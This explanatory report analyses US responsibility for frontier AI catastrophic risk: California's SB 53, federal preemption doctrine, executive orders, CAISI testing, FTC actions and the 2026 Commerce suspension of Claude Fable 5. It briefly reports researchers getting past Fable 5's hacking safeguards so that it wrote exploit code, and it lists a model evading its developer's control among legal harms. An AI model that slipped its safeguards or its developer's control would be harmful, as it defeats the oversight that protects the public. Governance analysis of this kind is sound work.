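# Who is responsible for frontier AI risk in the United States: federal government, states and companies

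## The four tasks of responsibility and who can carry them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a small number of companies train at great expense and offer to the public, businesses and governments. Lawmakers worry that these models could help someone build a biological weapon, contribute to a large cyberattack or escape their developer's control, causing harm far beyond the company and its customers. No single institution in the United States is responsible for preventing such harm or paying for it. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on the debate in early December. Some states have passed narrower laws on the most capable models, and the companies have made promises of their own.

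### The terms

Lawmakers have mostly settled on one definition of "frontier model". California's SB 53 of September 2025 is typical, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces its text. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Computing power is only a stand-in for danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts to work out whether the law will apply.

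A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. "Large" developers have heavier duties. In California, a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts companies by spending on AI development as well as revenue. Its tiers begin at $1 billion and $10 billion of such spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

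Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. In California it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
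- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Falling share prices do not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere. The numerical thresholds are political choices. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The words "single incident" matter at least as much as the numbers, because a model that helped two thousand unconnected fraudsters steal a million dollars each would cause $2 billion of damage and still fall outside the definition.

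Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after a company has taken every precaution that the law requires or that it has promised to take. This risk is never zero, so a disaster could happen even if everyone involved obeyed every rule, and lawmakers acknowledge this. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, mitigation would be acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a model could pass with considerable risk remaining.

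### Acting, answering and paying

People who argue about who is "responsible" for AI risk often mean different things by the word. They may mean who has to act, by testing a model or reporting an incident; who has to answer to a court, regulator or legislature for what happened; or who has to pay for the losses. One company can owe all three, but these duties can easily fall to different parties.

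In California, for example, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If a large developer fails to report, the state attorney general (the state's chief law officer) can sue it for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty is for failing to report and does not compensate anyone. A person hurt in the incident would need to bring a separate lawsuit under injury law, and the developer might lose that suit even if it had reported on time.

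Injury law has two main standards. Under negligence, a company owes damages for harm it caused by failing to take the care a reasonable company would have taken in its position. Under strict liability, a company owes damages for harm it caused no matter how careful it was. The choice between them largely decides who carries residual risk, because when a developer takes reasonable care and still causes harm, the victims bear the loss under negligence and the developer bears it under strict liability.

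Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note in *Federal Preemption*, a legal primer for Congress, that many courts will treat a manufacturer's compliance with government rules as evidence in its favour, but only some treat it as conclusive. A developer could therefore do everything SB 53 requires and still have to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care.

### What the tasks need

Responsibility for frontier AI risk consists, in practice, of four tasks: setting the rules, checking compliance, stopping a dangerous model and paying for harm. Each task requires legal authority, technical knowledge, access to the company and money, but in very different proportions.

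Setting rules requires authority above all, because only a legislature, or an agency acting under powers from a legislature, can make an unwilling company follow a standard. It requires knowledge almost as much, because a threshold that suits one year's models may miss the next year's. California requires its Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, with the first review due by January 2027.

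Checking depends on access. SB 53 lets developers redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those reasons are defensible, but an outsider who sees only the public version cannot tell whether the redacted parts would change their conclusion. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). A checker with that access would also need staff who can understand what they find, and would have to compete for them with the companies it inspects.

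Stopping a model depends mostly on speed and control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off without asking anyone. A government has to learn of the danger, find a legal power that covers the case, issue an order and defend it in court. SB 53 contains penalties but no power to order a frontier model out of service. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall the copies.

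Paying requires money and a legal rule that determines who owes it. The size of the damages makes this task difficult. Catastrophic risk starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, with no upper limit, and a bad enough incident could leave a developer judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages because they exceed its assets and insurance.

The four tasks can be split among different parties. In nuclear power, a federal agency sets and checks the safety rules, but injured people can sue under state law. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), when it upheld punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory over an employee's plutonium contamination. As Adkins and his co-authors explain, the court reasoned in part that Congress had agreed in 1957 to cover some of the plants' accident liability, which made sense only if victims could sue. For food labelling,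 Congress wrote a national rule that states can enforce but not change.

### What each party brings

Congress can legislate only under powers that the Constitution lists. The important one for AI companies is the power to regulate commerce between the states, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Laws that Congress makes within its powers override conflicting state laws, because the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it.

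Congress cannot just forbid the states to legislate on a subject, a limit that the political debate tends to overlook. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court requires a federal scheme that regulates private actors themselves. If that is right, a law that removed state AI rules without replacing them would be legally vulnerable, and Congress has to set some of the rules itself if it wants the states to stop.

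The federal government also has the better claim to expertise on weapons and national security. It already has a testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to recruit technical staff far more easily than states could. But in September 2025 they judged that the US government was still far from matching the technical capacity of Britain's AI Security Institute.

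States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, so they do not need a specific power listed in the Constitution. Most injury law also comes from the states, and judges have built up much of it case by case, so states have a role even where their legislatures have done nothing about AI. A lawsuit can bring out facts that a regulator never asked for. In *Asymmetrical Regulation*, Buzbee (2007) counts this among the things lost when federal law shuts out state courts.

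A state legislature answers to its own residents and has little reason to consider the costs its rules impose elsewhere. This may not matter much for AI in housing or insurance, since those markets are local and state officials know them. But a frontier model costs an enormous amount to develop and comparatively little to serve to each extra customer, and the same product goes to every state. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore find the case for federal rules strongest for frontier model development.

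Companies have the models and the information. They decide what to train and when to release or withdraw it, and they see worrying test results first. A developer can promise to hold back a risky model, but it has no authority to make competitors do the same, and its own revenue depends on whether it releases the model. Private auditors can add expertise and some independence from that financial interest, but they can see only what a contract or law entitles them to.

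So the public bodies have the authority but the companies have most of the knowledge, and SB 53 is largely an attempt to get information from the companies to officials who can use it.

### When federal and state rules meet

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It takes several forms, and the form determines how much authority a state keeps.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that certain state laws may not apply. Small differences in wording can have large effects. Adkins and colleagues explain that a clause displacing state "requirements" will normally block injury suits as well as state statutes, because a court's finding that a product was defective amounts to a requirement. But the Supreme Court allowed injury suits despite a boat-safety statute that displaced any state "law or regulation".

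Field preemption needs no such clause. Courts find it where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or where the federal interest is so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals are two such fields. Within them, federal law displaces even state rules that agree with it. The Supreme Court has warned against inferring field preemption merely because a federal scheme is detailed.

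Conflict preemption applies when a particular state rule clashes with a particular federal one. In the clearest case, complying with both is impossible. The Supreme Court's example is a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state law against selling avocados with less than 8 percent, which together leave no avocado that can legally be sold. Courts have also struck down state rules that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety restraints. At least two justices have since called for the court to abandon this kind of reasoning, though theirs was still a minority view in 2023.

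The most important choice for AI is between a federal floor and a federal ceiling. A floor sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a ceiling bars them from requiring more. Buzbee prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" because it leaves only one institution's decision in force.

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state required the same report within 24. A company that files after 50 hours has met the federal deadline but missed the state one. If the federal rule is a floor, both deadlines apply and the state can penalise the company. If the federal rule is a ceiling, only the federal deadline applies, so the company has complied.

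These two deadlines don't directly conflict, because a company that reports after 20 hours has obeyed both. The avocado problem would arise only if, say, the federal rule forbade disclosure for the first 48 hours so that investigators could work undisturbed. If Congress set the 72-hour deadline and wrote nothing about the states, the 24-hour rule would probably survive. To escape it, a company would have to convince a court that Congress had occupied the whole field or had chosen 72 hours as a deliberate maximum. Courts sometimes presume that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers, but Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

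Congress can remove the doubt with a clause that bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, which is a common formula. Such a clause overrides a state rule even if a company can obey both the state and federal rules. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court used this reasoning to set aside California slaughterhouse rules that slaughterhouses could have followed alongside the federal ones. The 24-hour deadline would be barred too. The state could still enact its own 72-hour deadline and let injured people sue over breaches of it, because the court has generally read the formula to allow state requirements that match the federal ones. The clause would therefore stop states from setting different rules, but not necessarily from helping with enforcement or compensation.

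California's SB 53 already lets a developer meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal standard instead, if the Office of Emergency Services has designated that standard as substantially equivalent or stricter. The designation would not be automatic for a 72-hour federal rule, which would be far stricter than California's ordinary 15-day deadline but looser than the 24 hours the state allows when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

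## What the federal government stopped requiring and what it still does

For nearly fifteen months, until January 2025, frontier developers had to report to the federal government. No federal rule now requires them to report on their models, and there is not yet a federal standard for reporting AI incidents that California could designate.

### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Developers had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights and how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests,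 in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can't impose duties on private companies unless a statute allows it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress meant the section for surveys of industrial capacity, not for ongoing oversight of a technology.

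The duty was also narrower than the debate about it suggested. Developers had to share their test results but did not have to pass any test, and the order gave nobody the power to block a release. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Trump could end the reporting duty without Congress because Congress had never voted on it. He left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could bring the reports back as long as Congress keeps renewing section 705, one of the act's temporary powers.

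### Testing by agreement

The Biden administration's AI Safety Institute continues under a new name, CAISI, and tests models that developers choose to give it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, agreeing to let officials assess new models before release for cybersecurity, misuse and other national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

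No statute establishes CAISI. A draft House bill of June 2026 would have done so and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Until such a law passes, CAISI cannot demand a model, set a deadline or delay a release, and an administration could close it without asking Congress.

CAISI has no legal powers, and it may also have lost the ability to influence companies by publishing what it finds. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. If so, outsiders will mostly learn about CAISI's evaluation of a model from the company that made it, and companies are more likely to share good results than bad ones.

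### The voluntary review of new models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a system in which developers could submit their most capable models for federal review.

The review begins with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". The definition doesn't include training compute or biological capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was only mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

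A developer that takes part can do three things under the order:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their own cyber defences.

The order does not specify what happens if reviewers find something alarming, and it expressly bars using the review to create a licensing or permit requirement. The administration had considered an early, unsigned draft that would have made the review mandatory and a later one that asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

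Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order's invitation to developers is public, but officials then decided to keep the framework private. The White House went through it with a select group of companies on August 4 and had no plans to release it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but the public still did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The framework remained unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

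There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could train models to score just under the threshold and attackers could learn what the government worries about. That argument does not justify secrecy about who participates or how officials pick trusted partners, for which the order gives no criteria. Lawyers also wondered from the start how voluntary the system would be. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates". Ten days after Trump signed the order, a different part of the government imposed a much more forceful mandate.

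### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls altogether on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

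The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, claimed that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reasons and that the technique had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later conceded that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

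Those tests support Anthropic's account, although Anthropic ran them and had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic tightened its safeguards and says the new version blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce had earlier used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this letter as the first known use of export controls to regulate access to an AI model.

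It is not clear that the law allows Commerce's order. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even if it happens in California. But people who use Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that it decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce also cited a provision about military intelligence users from specific countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners.

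Commerce's best reply is probably that even ordinary access could let a foreign company extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the rules exempt the compiled version of ordinary software from the ban on releases to foreigners within the United States, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

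Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government's position and finds its authority at least plausible. Yet he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

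Even if the order was lawful, it was an awkward way to stop a dangerous model. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving American customers, including criminals. A control on foreign access also does little about a model that becomes dangerous during training or inside the company.

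The federal government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in exchange for commitments from the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick added that the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. No other developer had to accept these terms.

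The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that on June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, while objecting that this should not become the long-term default. OpenAI complied without a letter, and the request may have been easier to accept because a competitor had lost its best product overnight two weeks earlier.

### Other powers the government could use

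The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the 2023 reports, also lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. He could use it to make a developer supply a model to the military. It would be poorly suited to stopping a model, because its purpose is to get things made for national defence.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used the act to ban some cloud services for Russia, so the act looks better suited to AI than export controls. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from it, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that a model's outputs might well qualify. An existing emergency order on information technology deals with imports, so it would not help much. If both the developer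 and the victims were American, the president would struggle to find a foreign interest to regulate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception cases are easier to bring. The commission could sue a developer that published a safety promise and then ignored it. To prove unfairness, the commission must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In either kind of case, a court could order the company to stop. But the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to recover money for consumers.

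The commission's power to demand information may matter more. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can order companies to answer questions and produce documents, so its inquiry is the closest current substitute for the reports that Biden required. It is still not very close, because the commission chooses what to ask and when to stop, and a developer has no continuing duty to tell it about the next model.

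The government can also apply pressure as a customer. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in June. Rozenshtein considers the label legally dubious. The label cannot take a model off the market, but a developer can lose a lot of business because of it.

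### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology official Emil Michael and the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor. They have 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the federal government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that they will look at how companies report breaches and other incidents, and at what the government could do better with the powers it already has.

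The Force coordinates and advises. The administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, and it has no powers of its own over private companies. It can compel a developer to do something only if one of the agencies involved uses its own legal authority. Ferguson's commission has some such authority. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which gives him access to information about threats but no authority to take a product off the market.

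### Whether national regulation has receded

"Deregulation" fairly describes the change in general federal rules. Developers had a binding federal duty to report, and Trump abolished it. He has since offered them a voluntary review and a voluntary White House Accord, while also trying to remove state AI laws through Executive Order 14365. Routine checking has become voluntary too. The federal government has never required developers to set money aside for the victims of a catastrophe.

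Trump's deregulation of AI did not end the government's ability to stop a dangerous model. Biden's order contained no means of taking a model off the market, but Trump's Commerce Department did so within hours, using a 2018 statute that had also been available to Biden. Trump's officials were willing to stretch the government's existing legal powers further than Biden's had.

Discretion of this kind has an advantage over general rules, because no threshold or annual report would have dealt with a safeguard failure discovered within three days of a model's release. If the Amazon researchers had found something as serious as Sacks claimed, most people would have wanted the government to act that evening and consult later. But nobody outside the dispute can tell whether the finding was that serious. Commerce sent the letter privately, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published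 it.

A developer in Anthropic's position could not have known what would get its model suspended. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking ability, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon in its quarrel with the company. His reaction may have been tactless rather than evidence of a vendetta, but without a published standard there is no good way to show that officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

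The courts offer limited help. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the law that normally lets judges overturn arbitrary agency action. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would be suing the department whose permission it needs to get its product back.

Discretion also makes it hard to hold officials responsible for doing nothing. Under the 2023 order, Commerce would have had any worrying test result on file, and Congress could have asked how it responded. Today a developer can decline the review, and officials breach no duty if nobody examines the model. Even if a developer takes part, Executive Order 14409 creates no right enforceable against the government, so people harmed by a model could not use the order to sue an agency that had reviewed it for 30 days and missed the danger.

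Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for a repeatable process, and Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out how. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes several pending bills that would create emergency powers to stop a model. Congress can investigate sooner than it can legislate. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. From January, the chairs will be able to subpoena the unpublished framework.

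## How Washington tries to displace state law without a statute

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill. The moratorium, which the House had passed in May, would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models, with no federal rules in their place. The Senate's version tied it to new broadband grants, because budget bills that need only a simple majority may not contain provisions unrelated to the budget.

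The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and he was certain to lose. Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On December 11, President Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365.

The White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a national standard made with Congress and, until one exists, for federal action against the "most onerous" state laws. It singles out only Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The order doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but it directs officials to look for state laws that unconstitutionally make developers "disclose or report information", and SB 53 consists mostly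 of disclosure and reporting duties.

### Why a president cannot preempt by order

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not executive orders. An order can displace state law only if it carries out a power the president already has under one of those sources. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court's judgment required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because Congress had never made such judgments binding in domestic law. Unlike Bush, Trump has no treaty obligation to support an order displacing state AI laws.

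The Senate's vote might count against the president. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), it pointed out that Congress had considered allowing such seizures five years earlier and decided against it. A state could make the same argument about the moratorium, but it would have limited force because Trump's order doesn't claim to cancel any state law and only gives instructions to federal officials.

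One of the order's instructions, which could lead to real preemption, told two White House advisers to draft a law that would displace conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, again seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The framework has no legal effect until Congress enacts it, and Congress had not done so by the end of November. From January, it will have to pass a House controlled by Democrats.

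### The litigation task force

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The attorney general chairs it, and its members are senior officials from across the department, including some from the office that argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts it with airline deregulation, where Congress let the airlines set their own fares and expressly barred the states from regulating them. The task force has no such statute to rely on. It has to find a legal flaw in each state law it challenges and persuade a judge, and the law normally stays in force in the meantime.

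The order suggests that some state laws are "preempted by existing Federal regulations". That argument would be hard to make against a frontier law, because Trump's deregulation has left few federal rules for such a law to conflict with. The government could reply that leaving developers alone is itself a federal policy, and that states are obstructing it. But a president's general preference for light regulation doesn't have the legal status of the policy in the airbag case, which gave carmakers a choice as part of a binding safety standard that regulators had issued under a statute.

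The task force is therefore more likely to rely on constitutional claims, and it can join suits that companies bring. Government support strengthens a company's case, but the company still needs a good legal argument.

### The condition on broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme in 2021, with about $42 billion to extend internet access. The order targets the money left over after the Trump administration pushed states towards cheaper projects. It gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to list "onerous" state AI laws and to issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order named no ineligible states and left the conditions to Commerce's notice, so it couldn't cut states off by itself, although news reports sometimes say it did.

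The order also told every agency to consider whether it could limit its discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while the grant lasted. A state that signed would not have to repeal its law, but the effect on developers would be much like that of the moratorium the Senate rejected.

Congress can use grants to obtain policies that it could not order directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But a condition must be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, relate to the purpose of the money, and not amount to coercion. The court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) because states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, could have lost funding worth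 over a tenth of a typical state budget.

Coercion is probably a weak argument against the BEAD condition, since the leftover money is much smaller and paid only once. States would do better to argue that Commerce lacks the authority to impose it. Congress itself wrote the drinking-age condition, but the 2021 broadband law does not mention AI regulation. During Trump's first term, a federal appeals court ruled that he could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised that condition either. States had also applied for their broadband money long before anyone connected it with AI laws, so they could hardly have known what they were accepting.

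The order tries to establish the required connection by telling Commerce to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband projects. That argument may have some merit for laws that affect the use of AI in running networks, but it's hard to see how a developer's published safety framework would delay a broadband project.

Even if a funding condition were lawful, a state could turn down the money and keep enforcing its law. *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) also reports an early attempt to use Congress's control over spending against the order. Six days after Trump signed it, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending federal money on carrying it out.

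### When an agency can displace state law

A federal agency can preempt state law if it acts within powers that Congress has given it. The case usually cited for this is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had tried to dictate how states accounted for the depreciation of telephone equipment when setting local rates. The Supreme Court sided with the states because an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power.

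That rule poses a problem for the part of Executive Order 14365 that most directly threatens frontier laws. The order directs the FCC to consider, within 90 days of Commerce publishing its list, a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace much of SB 53. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio, and training a model is not obviously a form of communication. The FCC has also lost a similar case. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out its attempt to ban state net-neutrality rules, after the commission had disclaimed the authority to impose such rules itself.

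The FTC has a better claim to be involved, because its ban on deceptive practices already applies to AI companies. The order gave it 90 days to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on July 1, sixteen weeks late, after a 2–0 vote.

*FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the agency's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers a system towards some other goal deceives them. A state law that requires the steering requires what federal law forbids, and is therefore, in the words of the proposed statement, "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

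Suppose a developer sells a model that ranks job applicants, and a state makes the developer liable if the rankings unlawfully disadvantage older people. The developer adjusts the model to reduce that risk and doesn't tell employers, who think it ranks applicants on merit alone. On the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the employers, and wanting to comply with state law is no defence.

But the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by clearly disclosing what its system aims at, so the developer could make the adjustment, disclose it and obey both laws. That leaves the FTC with the looser argument that the state law obstructs federal policy because it encourages changes that are difficult to disclose properly. The commission doesn't consider a line in the terms of service adequate disclosure, and it hasn't made clear whether a general notice that a system follows anti-discrimination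 law would be enough.

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and twenty colleagues from other states and the District of Columbia disputed that customers are deceived. They argued that most people expect a product to comply with the law, and that developers already shape their models' answers in many ways, such as making them refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction. They have a point, since an employer who buys a hiring tool would normally be more alarmed to learn that it broke discrimination law than that its developer had tried to prevent this.

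The FTC's document is also weak because it is only a policy statement. These are normally an agency's least binding kind of guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The commission has conceded that its statute does not expressly preempt state law, and courts have not been persuaded when agencies simply announce an implied conflict. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to drug regulators' assertion, in the introduction to a regulation, that their labelling rules preempted certain injury suits. A binding FTC rule against deceptive practices would have a much better chance of displacing a conflicting state law, but the commission would have to make it through a slow procedure that Congress laid down in 1975.

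The digital rights group EFF and two allies objected to the policy itself, arguing that the First Amendment does not allow the FTC to decide which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). They also warned that vague standards would let officials informally pressure developers.

The FTC's theory barely applies to a law like SB 53. Publishing a safety framework does not make a model's answers less truthful, and Arnold & Porter accepts that transparency and risk-management laws can arguably coexist with the ban on deception. A framework may lead a developer to block some accurate answers, such as instructions for making a pathogen, but that kind of precaution would normally be disclosed in the framework. The FTC can also sue developers that break their published promises, so federal and state law would both push developers to follow their frameworks.

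The FTC took comments until July 31, and its statement was still only a proposal in late November.

### Constitutional claims that need no federal rule

A company or the Justice Department can also challenge a state law directly under the Constitution. One argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on states that courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from unduly interfering with that commerce even where Congress has not acted. Its main effect is to prevent states from favouring their own businesses over out-of-state ones.

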